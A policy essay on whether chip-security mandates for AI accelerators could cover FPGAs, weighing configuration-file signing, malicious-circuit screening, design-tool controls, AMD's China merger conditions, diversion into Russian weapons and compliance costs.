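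Stronger features could be required later. Within two years of enactment, Commerce would have to assess improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. It could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first such requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. That would give AMD time to put a protected identity key in the next generation of Versal chips, though the June text would not oblige Commerce to ask for one as part of a location check.

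## Whether a rule can govern the configuration file

A regulator who cannot control an FPGA's circuits through fixed hardware might try to control the configuration file instead. Someone could check the file at several points before the chip loads it.

| Scheme | How it works | Where the check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The chip loads only files that its maker has signed | In the configuration controller |
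| Screening | A program examines each file and blocks it if it finds a forbidden circuit | On a computer or in the chip, before loading |
| Tool control | The maker's design software refuses to build certain designs, or records them | On the engineer's computer or the maker's server |

All three would probably need a new law. Blocking an owner's design restricts what the chip can do, and the text of the Chip Security Act would not direct the Commerce Department to require such a restriction.

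Suppose a telephone company processes the radio signals from its masts on FPGA cards in a data centre. Its design contains a 16-by-16 grid of multiply-accumulate circuits, used as a bank of filters that separates the incoming signal into 16 frequency bands. Later, the company decides to run a small neural network on the same cards.

### Signing by the maker

The company sends the finished configuration file to the FPGA maker, which signs it with a private key. Each time a card starts, the configuration controller checks the signature against a public key fixed in the chip and leaves the fabric blank if the check fails. As with a licence check, Altera could add this signature check to its Agilex firmware, but AMD would need new silicon for Versal.

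A signature shows who approved a file, but not what the circuit does. A customer could keep its design secret by sending the chipmaker only the file's hash, but the maker would then be approving a design it had never seen. This would still help somewhat, because the maker would know which customers were loading files and could stop signing for any that had diverted their chips. The maker can't identify and refuse AI accelerators, however, without examining the design.

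Many FPGA customers could not accept that. A defence contractor may have no legal right to show a classified radar design to a chip company. A trading firm's FPGA may contain the methods that make the firm faster than its rivals, and those rivals may buy from the same maker. The telephone company would have similar worries about its filters. Giving the key to a US government agency might reassure American defence contractors, but foreign customers would fear that the agency could study their designs or refuse to sign them. An independent laboratory would be more neutral, but holding the secrets of many companies and armed forces in one place would make it an obvious target for spies.

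As a compromise, the maker could certify the customer instead of the file. The maker would sign the telephone company's public key, and the chip would accept anything the company signs with the matching private key. The designs would stay secret, and revisions would need no approval. The maker would give up control over the designs but could decline to renew the certificate. Enforcing an expiry date is awkward, though, because an offline FPGA usually has no trustworthy source for the date, and its owner can give it the wrong one.

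Whoever holds the key has to protect it and keep the signing service running for as long as customers use the chips, which can be more than 20 years. According to the Atlantic Council, Microchip confirmed in 2024 that an intruder had accessed its server. The company's factories ran at reduced capacity, and it had trouble filling orders. If Microchip had also been signing every customer's files, a similar attack could have stopped customers from updating equipment they already owned.

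#### The cost of approving revisions

The cost of requiring approval for every configuration file depends on what approval involves. Ten engineers who each build two test versions a day produce about 5,000 files a year. Automatic signing would cost almost nothing per file. If a reviewer spent an hour on each file at $100 an hour, the company would pay $500,000 a year, and its engineers would have to wait before every test.

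The maker could instead sell development chips that load unsigned files, and require signatures only on chips in regular use. A company with monthly releases would then need 12 reviews a year. But anyone who wanted to run unapproved designs would try to buy development chips, so the maker would have to ration them. Urgent repairs would also need a faster route, since a two-week review of a security fix would leave the telephone network exposed in the meantime.

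Designs that swap parts of the fabric while running are harder to review. A design with four regions and five alternative circuits for each has 20 files but 625 possible combinations. A reviewer who approved each file separately would not necessarily know what the circuits could do together.

### Screening for harmful circuits

Researchers have made progress in detecting some kinds of harmful circuits. They usually aim to protect an FPGA's owner from an attacker, or a cloud company from a customer.

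*MaliGNNoma* (Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) looks for circuits that attack other users of the same FPGA. Such a circuit switches so rapidly that the chip's supply voltage drops, which can cause errors in a neighbouring circuit or crash the whole chip. The simplest type uses ring oscillators, loops of logic whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The paper treats each netlist as a graph, with components as points and wires as lines between them, and trains a neural network to recognise dangerous patterns. The network classified 98.24 percent of designs correctly, and 97.88 percent of those it flagged were harmful. It could also locate the harmful part of a circuit.

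Initial runs on an AMD board confirmed that each harmful design caused errors in neighbouring circuits, which provided a physical test of whether a design belonged in the forbidden class.

Attackers have repeatedly found ways around simpler checks. After cloud companies began to block loops of logic, researchers built oscillators that the check did not detect. Others produced the same voltage drops with conflicting memory accesses or ordinary-looking circuits, and some hid the attack among cryptographic circuits. Alrahis and colleagues compared their program with five earlier scanners. All five could detect self-oscillating circuits, but only one could detect attacks hidden among harmless circuits, and only one could detect attacks built from ordinary sequential logic.

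#### Working from the file alone

This method requires the netlist, which a chip buyer has no reason to hand over. Some researchers try to recover the netlist from the configuration file, but *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith and Karakchi, 2025) argues that this can be slow and may depend on files from the design process, and instead examines the binary configuration file directly.

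Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026) developed the approach further in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*. Their program looks for hardware Trojans, hidden circuits that leak data or disrupt the rest of the design. One part examines a 4,096-byte stretch of the file, and another calculates 278 statistics, including how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. They tested it on 1,383 files, made from 23 benchmark designs by varying the layout of the circuits.

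The program caught 127 of 134 harmful files in the test set and missed 7, or about 5 percent. Its overall accuracy of 91 percent implies that it flagged roughly 18 of about 143 harmless files, or 13 percent. That many false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where harmful files are rare. If 10 of 10,000 files were harmful, the program would flag nine or ten of them and nearly 1,300 harmless files.

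Screening one file took 16.4 seconds on a small board, almost all of it spent calculating the statistics. Stahle-Smith and colleagues estimate that a dedicated circuit could calculate them in about 46 milliseconds as the file passed through, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to screening.

Encryption is a bigger problem for screening. Alrahis and colleagues point out that a properly encrypted file looks like random data, so nobody can screen it without the key. A chipmaker could get around this by putting the screening circuit inside the configuration controller, where it would check the file after decryption. The telephone company's design would then stay secret from everyone outside the chip. But the owner of such a chip can privately test designs against the screen as many times as they like. The design software can produce many layouts of the same circuit, and if each had an independent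 5 percent chance of getting through, at least one of 20 would do so about two times in three. Stahle-Smith and colleagues leave deliberately disguised designs to future work.

### Why an AI accelerator is harder to recognise

A circuit that crashes neighbouring circuits is harmful whatever its owner intends, but whether a circuit is an AI accelerator depends partly on the data it processes. Radar, video and wireless equipment all multiply many numbers by coefficients and add the results, which is also most of what a neural network does.

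The telephone company's grid calculates 16 outputs, each from 16 inputs:

*yᵢ* = *cᵢ*₁*x*₁ + *cᵢ*₂*x*₂ + … + *cᵢ*₁₆*x*₁₆

When the grid works as a filter bank, the *x* values are the last 16 samples of the radio signal, and each row of *c* values selects one frequency band. When it runs a neural network, the *x* values come from the previous layer, and the *c* values are the network's weights. Both uses rely on the same multipliers, adders and wires. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs can also run on the grid if the company divides its weights into 65,536 blocks of 16 by 16 and adds up the partial results.

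Suppose the company stores its coefficients in registers so that it can adjust the filters as radio conditions change. It can then load neural-network weights into those registers instead, without changing the configuration file. The file's hash therefore stays the same, the maker's signature remains valid, and a screening program returns the same result. A network also needs a simple non-linear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, but the server's processor can do that for a small network.

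Better file analysis cannot solve this problem when the same file serves both uses. A screen could only test whether the design can run a neural network, and a great many filters would meet that test.

#### What a screen could still find

Some AI designs would be easier to recognise. To generate text for one user, a language model needs new weights almost continuously. At 400 megahertz, replacing all 256 one-byte weights on every clock cycle takes 102 gigabytes per second, so the design needs a very wide path from memory to the coefficient registers. A filter bank keeps its coefficients much longer, so it rarely needs such a path. Special circuits for unpacking 4-bit weights would also help identify an AI design.

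These clues disappear when the network is small enough to keep its weights on the chip, or when the grid uses each block of weights for many inputs before loading the next. A screen for multipliers would also miss much of LUT-LLM, which relies on table lookups instead.

The program by Stahle-Smith and colleagues also sorts files into seven families of design, with nearly perfect accuracy. None of the families consists of neural-network accelerators, and three are general collections of academic test circuits. Because all the files come from 23 designs, the program may have learned to recognise those designs rather than the functions they perform. The result is reasonable evidence that a screen could spot a published AI accelerator that someone had copied with few changes, but it doesn't show that software can recognise a design's purpose.

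A regulator could avoid having to judge a design's purpose by limiting how much arithmetic the design may contain. Design software can easily count the hard multipliers in a netlist, though multipliers built from lookup tables are harder to identify. But such a limit would add little for most FPGAs, because their peak speed is already below the 3A090 thresholds. The VC2802 is the main exception, and a check on it would have to examine the AI Engines' programs as well as the fabric.

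### Control through design software

The FPGA maker's software is a better place for a check than the finished configuration file, because it turns the telephone company's Verilog into a netlist before anyone encrypts the result. Engineers also already depend on this software.

There is a precedent for recording designs. For years, a feature of Xilinx's Vivado software called WebTalk sent the company statistics about customers' designs, such as how many multipliers and lookup tables they used. Users of the free edition could not turn it off. A similar record would show that the telephone company had built a grid of 256 multipliers, but not whether the grid held filter coefficients or neural network weights. Computers without an internet connection, which are common in defence work, would send nothing.

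Refusing designs would work best against customers who use the chipmaker's own AI software. AMD and Altera offer tools that convert a trained neural network to run on their chips, and they could check a customer's identity before supplying the tools. A skilled team could still write its own accelerator in an ordinary hardware language, as most researchers who run language models on FPGAs do.

Licence terms give makers some legal control. Altera's Quartus software, for example, puts a notice on its output files that limits their use to programming Altera's chips. A maker could add a ban on unapproved AI accelerators and end the licence of any customer who broke it. This might deter the telephone company, which needs support and wants to avoid a lawsuit, but it would do little to deter a buyer who had already smuggled the chips. Copies of the software already installed would also keep working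 without the new checks.

Open-source tools offer another way around the maker's software. Yosys converts Verilog into a netlist, and nextpnr places the parts and chooses the wiring. To support Lattice's iCE40 chips, volunteers built many small designs with the official tools, compared the resulting files and worked out what each bit controlled. Similar projects cover other Lattice families and some older AMD chips. Support is much weaker for large Versal and Agilex devices, which a mandate would be most likely to cover. Makers could try to block such projects through their licences, but customers may resist. In 2020, Lattice added a clause against reverse engineering its configuration files and dropped it after open-source developers complained.

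The maker could close this gap by combining tool control with signing, so that the chip loads only files from the official software. The signing key could not safely be stored in a program on the customer's computer, because the customer could extract it. The signing would therefore have to happen on a server that the customer did not control.

### Amazon's cloud FPGAs

Amazon already works this way with the FPGAs it rents out. Part of each chip holds a fixed design called the shell, which connects the FPGA to the server. The customer's circuit goes into the rest of the fabric.

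If the telephone company rented these FPGAs, its engineers would build the filter bank with AMD's Vivado, on their own computers or on Amazon's. Vivado would produce a design checkpoint, which contains the circuit with its parts placed and connected. The company would submit the checkpoint to Amazon, which would check it and produce the configuration file. AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* describes the finished image as compiled, encrypted and signed. The company would receive only an identification number, which it would use to load the image onto a rented FPGA. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, customers of the older F1 service never see the configuration file itself.

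Amazon's arrangement therefore combines all three schemes, and it works for several reasons:

- Amazon owns the chips and keeps them in its buildings, so a customer cannot attach a programming cable or replace the keys.
- Customers have to submit a checkpoint if they want to use the service, and those with designs too secret to share can buy their own FPGAs.
- The checks look for a narrow class of circuits that could damage the service. Alrahis and colleagues found that cloud companies' checks mainly target ring oscillators.
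- Amazon has a strong reason to make the checks work. In one estimate that Alrahis and colleagues cite, an attack costs the cloud company ten times as much in downtime as it costs the attacker.

Amazon has no similar reason to stop customers from running neural networks, which are a selling point for cloud FPGAs. Today's AI-chip rules don't give it one either, because the VU47P chips in its current F2 service have a TPP of only about 400. If a law required Amazon to look for AI accelerators, it would have the netlist and could find obvious ones, but it would still have trouble with the telephone company's grid.

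A cloud company can get better evidence from the customer's identity and behaviour. Ansari reviews a proposal for providers to check who their large customers are, count the chip-hours each one uses and issue warnings when one nears a legal limit. This would not require access to the customer's data or code. A customer could divide the work among several providers to stay below the limit, so the providers would need to share information.

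Little of this applies to chips that companies sell. A buyer who has the board controls its power, memory and programming connections, and does not need Amazon's shell. A maker could require buyers to send every design to its server, but that would be the signing scheme again, with its problems of secrecy and cost. The method would apply to a cloud company that bought covered FPGAs and agreed to check its customers' designs, as long as regulators trusted that company. Regulators could also let some customers rent a covered FPGA but not buy one.

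### China's conditions on AMD

A rule that restricted configuration files could also conflict with promises AMD made to China. In January 2022, China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved AMD's purchase of Xilinx on several conditions. The companies' commitments, set out in *关于超威半导体公司收购赛灵思公司股权案的附加限制性条件承诺方案* (2022), cover both supply and programmability.

AMD must continue to supply Xilinx FPGAs, software and accessories to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It may not refuse, restrict or delay supply to customers there, offer them worse terms than before the merger or substantially change the earlier business model. It must also keep developing Xilinx's FPGA families and maintain their "flexibility and programmability", as Ashurst's *SAMR conditionally approves two mergers in the technology sector* translates the phrase. In a dispute, a neutral technical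 expert hired by the monitoring trustee decides whether programmability has fallen. Other conditions ban forced bundling and require the FPGAs to work with other companies' processors.

The conditions last six years, until January 2028, and AMD has to report on its compliance every six months. After the six years, AMD may apply to have them lifted, and Global Times reports that the regulator will then decide. AMD can apply earlier if market competition or the company itself changes greatly.

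Mandatory signing would be the hardest scheme to reconcile with these promises. Customers who could previously load any valid design would need AMD's permission, even though the fabric would have as many lookup tables as before. An expert would probably call that a loss of programmability, and Chinese customers could add that waiting for approval delayed their supply. A screen that blocked only AI designs would raise the same objection on a smaller scale. Software that only recorded designs would leave programmability intact, but it could break the promise of equal treatment if AMD applied it only to Chinese customers. Applying the restrictions only to exports to other countries might not help, because the programmability condition does not mention the Chinese market.

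AMD could argue that the conditions do not cover every Versal chip, since the text never defines "Xilinx FPGA" and AMD markets Versal as a separate kind of adaptive device. But Xilinx was already selling Versal before the merger, and the commitments refer to its product plans from that time. Altera, AMD's main rival, is not a party to these commitments, so the same US mandate could create a legal risk for AMD that Altera would not face.

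#### The Nvidia precedent

Obeying US law may not be an adequate defence in China. Nvidia accepted similar supply conditions when it bought the networking equipment maker Mellanox in 2020. China opened an investigation in December 2024 and preliminarily found nine months later that Nvidia had broken the merger terms and antitrust law. Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with US export controls, which forced it to supply weaker products to China, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

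Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) gives the maximum fine for such violations as 10 percent of the previous year's revenue. For AMD, that would be about $2.6 billion based on 2024 revenue. However, China has not announced a final decision against Nvidia, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) reports that China agreed to end its antitrust investigations of US chip companies. Beijing may therefore gain more from using the threat in negotiations than from collecting fines.

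A US law on configuration files is very unlikely to take effect before AMD's six-year term ends in January 2028. The conflict could still continue after that. Nvidia became eligible to apply for release from its own conditions in April 2026, but they remain binding until the Chinese regulator formally lifts them, and AMD may be in the same position.

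## Makers, distributors and devices a mandate would miss

Even if a mandate legally covers FPGAs, regulators still have to apply it to the chips. For data-centre GPUs, they can start from a fairly short list of buyers and buildings. FPGAs are distributed much more widely, often inside other companies' equipment, and many of those in use were made long before anyone proposed a security mechanism.

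### How FPGAs reach their users

A single FPGA model can have many part numbers. In XCZU47DR-2FFVE1156I, the order code for an AMD radio chip, ZU47DR is the model, 2 is the speed grade, FFVE1156 is a package with 1,156 contacts, and I means an industrial temperature range. A model with three speed grades, four packages and two temperature ranges would have 24 codes for the same silicon, and a customs officer would have to match each one to its model.

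AMD and Altera sell directly to their largest customers and to most others through distributors such as Avnet and DigiKey. In the years before AMD bought it, Xilinx made more than a third of its sales through Avnet alone. Many orders are small. The Insider's *Poor man's lend-lease*, an investigation into Russian chip imports, describes a company that bought Altera FPGAs at $4,000 or more each, in orders of anywhere from one or two to a hundred. Two or three inspectors visited the company even when it wanted only a few chips.

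Such visits cost more per chip when orders are small. If a visit costs $2,000, checking 10,000 GPUs in a single data centre costs 20 cents per chip. Checking 10,000 FPGAs spread across 500 customers takes 500 visits and costs $100 per chip.

Companies that buy FPGAs often build them into products they sell to others. The Atlantic Council cites Nokia equipment in AT&T's 5G network and the driver-assistance system in Volvo's EX90. The car's owner has no reason to know it contains an FPGA, and the company that bought the chip may not know where the car is.

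Sales of data-centre GPUs are more concentrated. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of Nvidia's revenue. But direct customers are often not the final users. Tavenner reports that an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. The bigger difference is in where the chips end up, since most data-centre GPUs are installed in large groups, with power and a network connection.

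According to Tavenner, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria, while inventory software fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

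For most FPGAs, pings would lose much of that advantage. A chip in a distributor's warehouse has no power, so it can't reply, and it may stay there for years because equipment makers stock up on parts for long-lived products. A chip in a radar has power but often no internet connection. An investigator has a reason to visit when a GPU sold to a data centre stops replying, but an FPGA may never reply even though it is where it should be. FPGA cards in data-centre servers are an exception, because an operator can check them the same way as GPUs if the chips can sign a reply.

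### The dispute over AMD's radio chips

In 2026 Puzhi, a circuit board maker, offered a software-defined radio on the American crowdfunding site Crowd Supply. According to Puzhi's *PZSDR P047 RF-ADC and RF-DAC* (2026), the radio costs $6,699, Puzhi makes the boards in Shanghai, and the distributor Mouser ships them worldwide.

The board uses AMD's ZU47DR, an RFSoC (radio-frequency system on chip). The chip combines FPGA fabric and Arm processors with circuits that convert radio signals to digital data and back. Each of its eight inputs can sample a signal 5 billion times a second. Telephone equipment, satellite links, test instruments and radar use such chips. According to *PZSDR*, an article for radio enthusiasts, Puzhi has synchronised seven boards, making them suitable for phased-array radar, which steers its beam by coordinating many antennas.

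Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, then accused AMD of dumping American military chips in China at a quarter of the price that American companies pay, according to 凤凰网's *分析师向AMD开炮* (2026). Shilov (2026) reported the accusation in less detail in *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One ZU47DR, official US price | $36,000 |
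| The same chip for US companies buying in volume, according to Patel | $4,000–5,000 |
| The same chip as quoted to the Chinese project, according to Patel | About $1,000 |
| The same chip in China now, according to a commenter | About $800 |
| Puzhi's complete board | $6,699 or $8,749, depending on the source |

AMD denied selling or shipping the chip directly to restricted regions. It said that any such shipment would break its policies, and that it investigates suspected diversion and stops doing business with companies that break the law. Patel replied that the low price showed a serious gap in export controls whether or not AMD had made the sale.

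The $36,000 figure exaggerates the difference, because single FPGAs cost far more than those bought in volume. Patel's volume price is a better comparison, and it still leaves a gap of four or five times. *PZSDR* concludes that AMD must be giving Asian manufacturers better prices. But the chips could also have come from a dealer selling a telephone company's surplus or parts salvaged from old base stations. Critics quoted by 凤凰网 point out that most of these chips go to telecommunications companies and that FPGAs pass through many middlemen. Nobody has published evidence of where Puzhi's chips came from, so the accusation against AMD is unproven.

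Patel's broader point about export controls is stronger. Avnet and DigiKey were quoting Western customers lead times of 40 to 52 weeks for the chip, while Puzhi promised to ship finished boards on November 6.

凤凰网 gives the chip's export code as 3A001.a.14, which covers chips that digitise signals at high speed and then store or process the data. Exporters need a licence to send it to China and would almost certainly not get one. A licence exception lets them sell such parts to civilian companies in many other countries, so the first sale could have been legal even if a later transfer to China was not.

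An AI-chip mandate would not have covered this part. Its 4,272 hard multipliers have a TPP of about 180, roughly a ninth of the lowest threshold in 3A090, and the Chip Security Act does not list plain 3A001.a.14. The chip's use in a radio is also weak evidence of AI use. *PZSDR* mentions a similar board, the AntSDR T510, that combines the same FPGA with an Nvidia Jetson specifically for AI work.

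### American FPGAs in Russian weapons

The best evidence of FPGA diversion comes from weapons Russia has used in Ukraine. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) compiles counts by the British defence institute RUSI, the KSE Institute in Kyiv and Ukraine's anti-corruption agency. TechRadar's *AMD FPGA and Micron memory found in Russia's Iskander-1000 ballistic missile* reports a count for one missile that Ukraine's defence intelligence service added in September 2026.

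| Investigator | What it counted | American parts |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI, August 2022 | 450 foreign components | 318 (71%) |
| KSE Institute, June 2023 | 1,057 foreign components | About two thirds |
| Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, by February 2024 | 2,797 foreign components | 2,007 (72%) |
| Ukraine's defence intelligence, September 2026 | 140 components of the Iskander-1000, including Russian ones | 63 (45%) |

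By November 13, 2026, the intelligence service's public database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons. These totals include many kinds of electronics, so they don't show how many FPGAs Russia used. According to the transcript of a September 2024 Senate hearing (Rev, 2024), Intel, which then owned Altera, made over 5 percent of recovered components, and AMD made nearly 5 percent. Those shares include ordinary processors.

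Investigators have identified individual FPGAs in Russian weapons, though. A photograph in Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank* (2022) shows an Altera Cyclone II from the navigation system of a Tornado-S guided rocket. The Insider reports Xilinx chips in the navigation system of the Kh-101, the type of cruise missile that hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. One of them, the XC2V1000, is from a family Xilinx launched in 2001. Its 11,520 logic cells and 40 hard multipliers give it a TPP of less than 1.

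#### How the chips got there

In *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry* (Scurry, 2024), AMD's chief compliance officer told the Senate that the AMD chips recovered from battlefields are typically FPGAs and many years old, some more than a decade. Buyers want them, according to the testimony, because they last a long time and can be moved from one application to another. Many carry false markings or are counterfeit, which makes them hard to trace.

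Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces recovered weapons, told the same subcommittee that a growing share of the American chips in Russian weapons dated from after the 2022 invasion. His account is compatible with the earlier one because he was describing American chips in general. Old stock may explain many of the FPGAs, but it can't explain the whole trade in American chips.

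Customs records also suggest that Russia received new supplies. The Insider found that Russia imported at least $216 million of Xilinx-branded products and $120 million of Altera-branded products in the two years after the invasion. One shipment in February 2023 contained boards with the Virtex UltraScale+ VU19P, a chip that costs more than $80,000. The boards went from the United States to Russia through Uzbekistan, and some cargo had the same declared weight on both legs, which suggests nobody had repacked it. Blocking one importer does little, because setting up a new Russian company costs about $300.

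#### Signs of AI use

ID Solution, the Russian importer of the VU19P boards, has links to Merusoft, a facial-recognition company. Of these cases, this one comes closest to AI on FPGAs. The Insider suggests that ID Solution's purchases could be used to build a supercomputer, but the VU19P is poorly suited to neural networks, and ID Solution also resells FPGAs to others.

None of the evidence from the missiles shows their FPGAs running neural networks. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a possible sign of AI in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, but it was an Nvidia Jetson Orin module rather than an FPGA. Even the fastest Orin module has a TPP of only about 1,100, so a data-centre mandate would miss these modules too.

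### Chips already sold

The Chip Security Act would apply to products exported after its requirements take effect. It would not change chips that companies already own.

This gap would close much more slowly for FPGAs than for GPUs. If companies buy the same number of chips every year and use each one for five years, every chip in use will have the new feature five years after the rule starts. If they use each chip for 20 years, only a quarter will have it by then. Buyers who want to avoid the feature can also buy used chips.

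### Chinese makers

A mandate would also miss chips that China designs and makes for itself. The four best-known Chinese FPGA makers offer parts far smaller than AMD's largest. The table lists a large FPGA from each.

| Maker | Part | Process | Logic | Hard multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan Microelectronics | JFM7VX690T | 28 nm | 693,000 cells | 3,600 |
| Pango | Titan-2 PG2T390H | 28 nm | 390,000 cells | 840 |
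| Anlogic | PH1A400 | 28 nm | About 400,000 cells | Fewer than Fudan's |
| Gowin | GW5AT-138 | 22 nm | 138,000 lookup tables | 298 |

The Fudan chip has a TPP of about 90 at 500 megahertz. The company has also described a line of chips that combine FPGA fabric with AI circuits and reach up to 128 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, the fastest version has a TPP of 1,024, which is close to that of AMD's VC1902 but below the 3A090 thresholds.

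The Commerce Department put Fudan Microelectronics on the Entity List in September 2025. The Pentagon named Gowin as a Chinese military company in January 2021 but left it off the replacement list that June. Neither kind of listing can make a Chinese company put a security feature in its chips.

These parts are too weak to matter much for AI, but they are good enough for some weapons. Gowin's chip has about twelve times as much logic as the XC2V1000 in the Kh-101, and War & Sanctions lists Gowin among the makers whose parts investigators have found. Russia still seems to prefer Western chips for its most demanding systems. Only three of the 140 components in the Iskander-1000 came from China, and Ukrainian intelligence says the most critical parts, including the FPGAs, came from American and Taiwanese companies.

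Chinese reconfigurable chips without FPGA fabric are much more relevant to AI. Tsing Micro, a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, makes coarse-grained arrays. It rates its TX81 module at 512 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 8,192, about half the H100's and well above the main threshold of 4,800.

American law has some reach over such chips. The Senate subcommittee describes foreign direct product rules, which restrict goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Together with the presumption foundries must apply to advanced chips, these rules can keep Tsing Micro from using a Taiwanese or Korean factory. Commerce can also warn companies in other countries against using Chinese AI chips, as it did with Huawei's in May 2025. But if a Chinese foundry makes the TX81 and a Chinese data centre buys it, American officials can't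 practically require a location check. A mandate could bind AMD's and Altera's exports and perhaps delay Chinese rivals, but it couldn't govern the chips those rivals sell in China.

### All FPGAs or only a few

Lawmakers could respond to these gaps by extending the mandate to every FPGA. A rough estimate of the cost assumes an average price of $25 and a required feature that adds $1 to each chip. The $10 billion FPGA market would then amount to 400 million chips a year, and the feature would cost $400 million a year, or 4 percent of sales. The burden would be heaviest on the cheapest parts, since $1 is a fifth of the price of a $5 chip.

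Redesigning older FPGAs could cost as much again, because many have no protected key for signing a location reply and would need new silicon. If new masks and testing cost $5 million per model, changing 100 models would cost $500 million. Makers of aircraft and medical equipment would then have to retest their products with the new chips. Some FPGA makers would probably stop exporting older models instead, which would hurt customers who chose FPGAs because they stay available for decades.

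A mandate limited to data-centre parts at or near the 3A090 thresholds would be far cheaper. If makers exported 50,000 such cards a year, a feature that added $100 to each card would cost $5 million annually. The VC2802 is the only current FPGA that clearly needs attention, so AMD might only have to redesign that chip or account for the cards that use it through inspections.

The 2024 Senate hearing covered company compliance rather than features inside chips, but its arguments also apply to those features. Scurry argued that diversion is too large a problem for one company and that criminal networks, old stock and counterfeits put much of it beyond AMD's control. AMD already screened customers, collected distributors' sales records and inspected some distributors in person. It was also exploring anti-diversion features for its products.

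The subcommittee called the industry's efforts "abjectly lacking". None of the four companies it studied, including AMD and Intel, audited all its distributors every year. It argued that the companies could afford to do more, since banks already have to trace money, which is even more interchangeable than chips.

The comparison with banks is only partly convincing. A bank transfer leaves records at two regulated institutions, while a dealer can resell a tray of FPGAs for cash. Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 involved more than 800,000 transactions, too many for officials to examine one by one. But the subcommittee is right that makers could audit their distributors every year, which would cost far less than redesigning every FPGA.

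Supporters of location checks, such as the CSET researchers, expect them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than stop smuggling. That is a reasonable argument for putting the checks in data-centre cards that stay online, but a weak one for putting them in every FPGA. An FPGA in a missile will not respond to a location check, and a Russian buyer can use older chips without the feature.

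The narrower mandate is therefore the better choice for AI. Weapons need a different remedy, and distributors could provide part of it by recording who buys each chip. AMD's UltraScale+ chips already contain a unique factory number that a connected computer can read. If AMD and its distributors recorded that number at each sale, an investigator who recovered a working chip could identify its last recorded buyer. The chip would need no new circuit or network connection.
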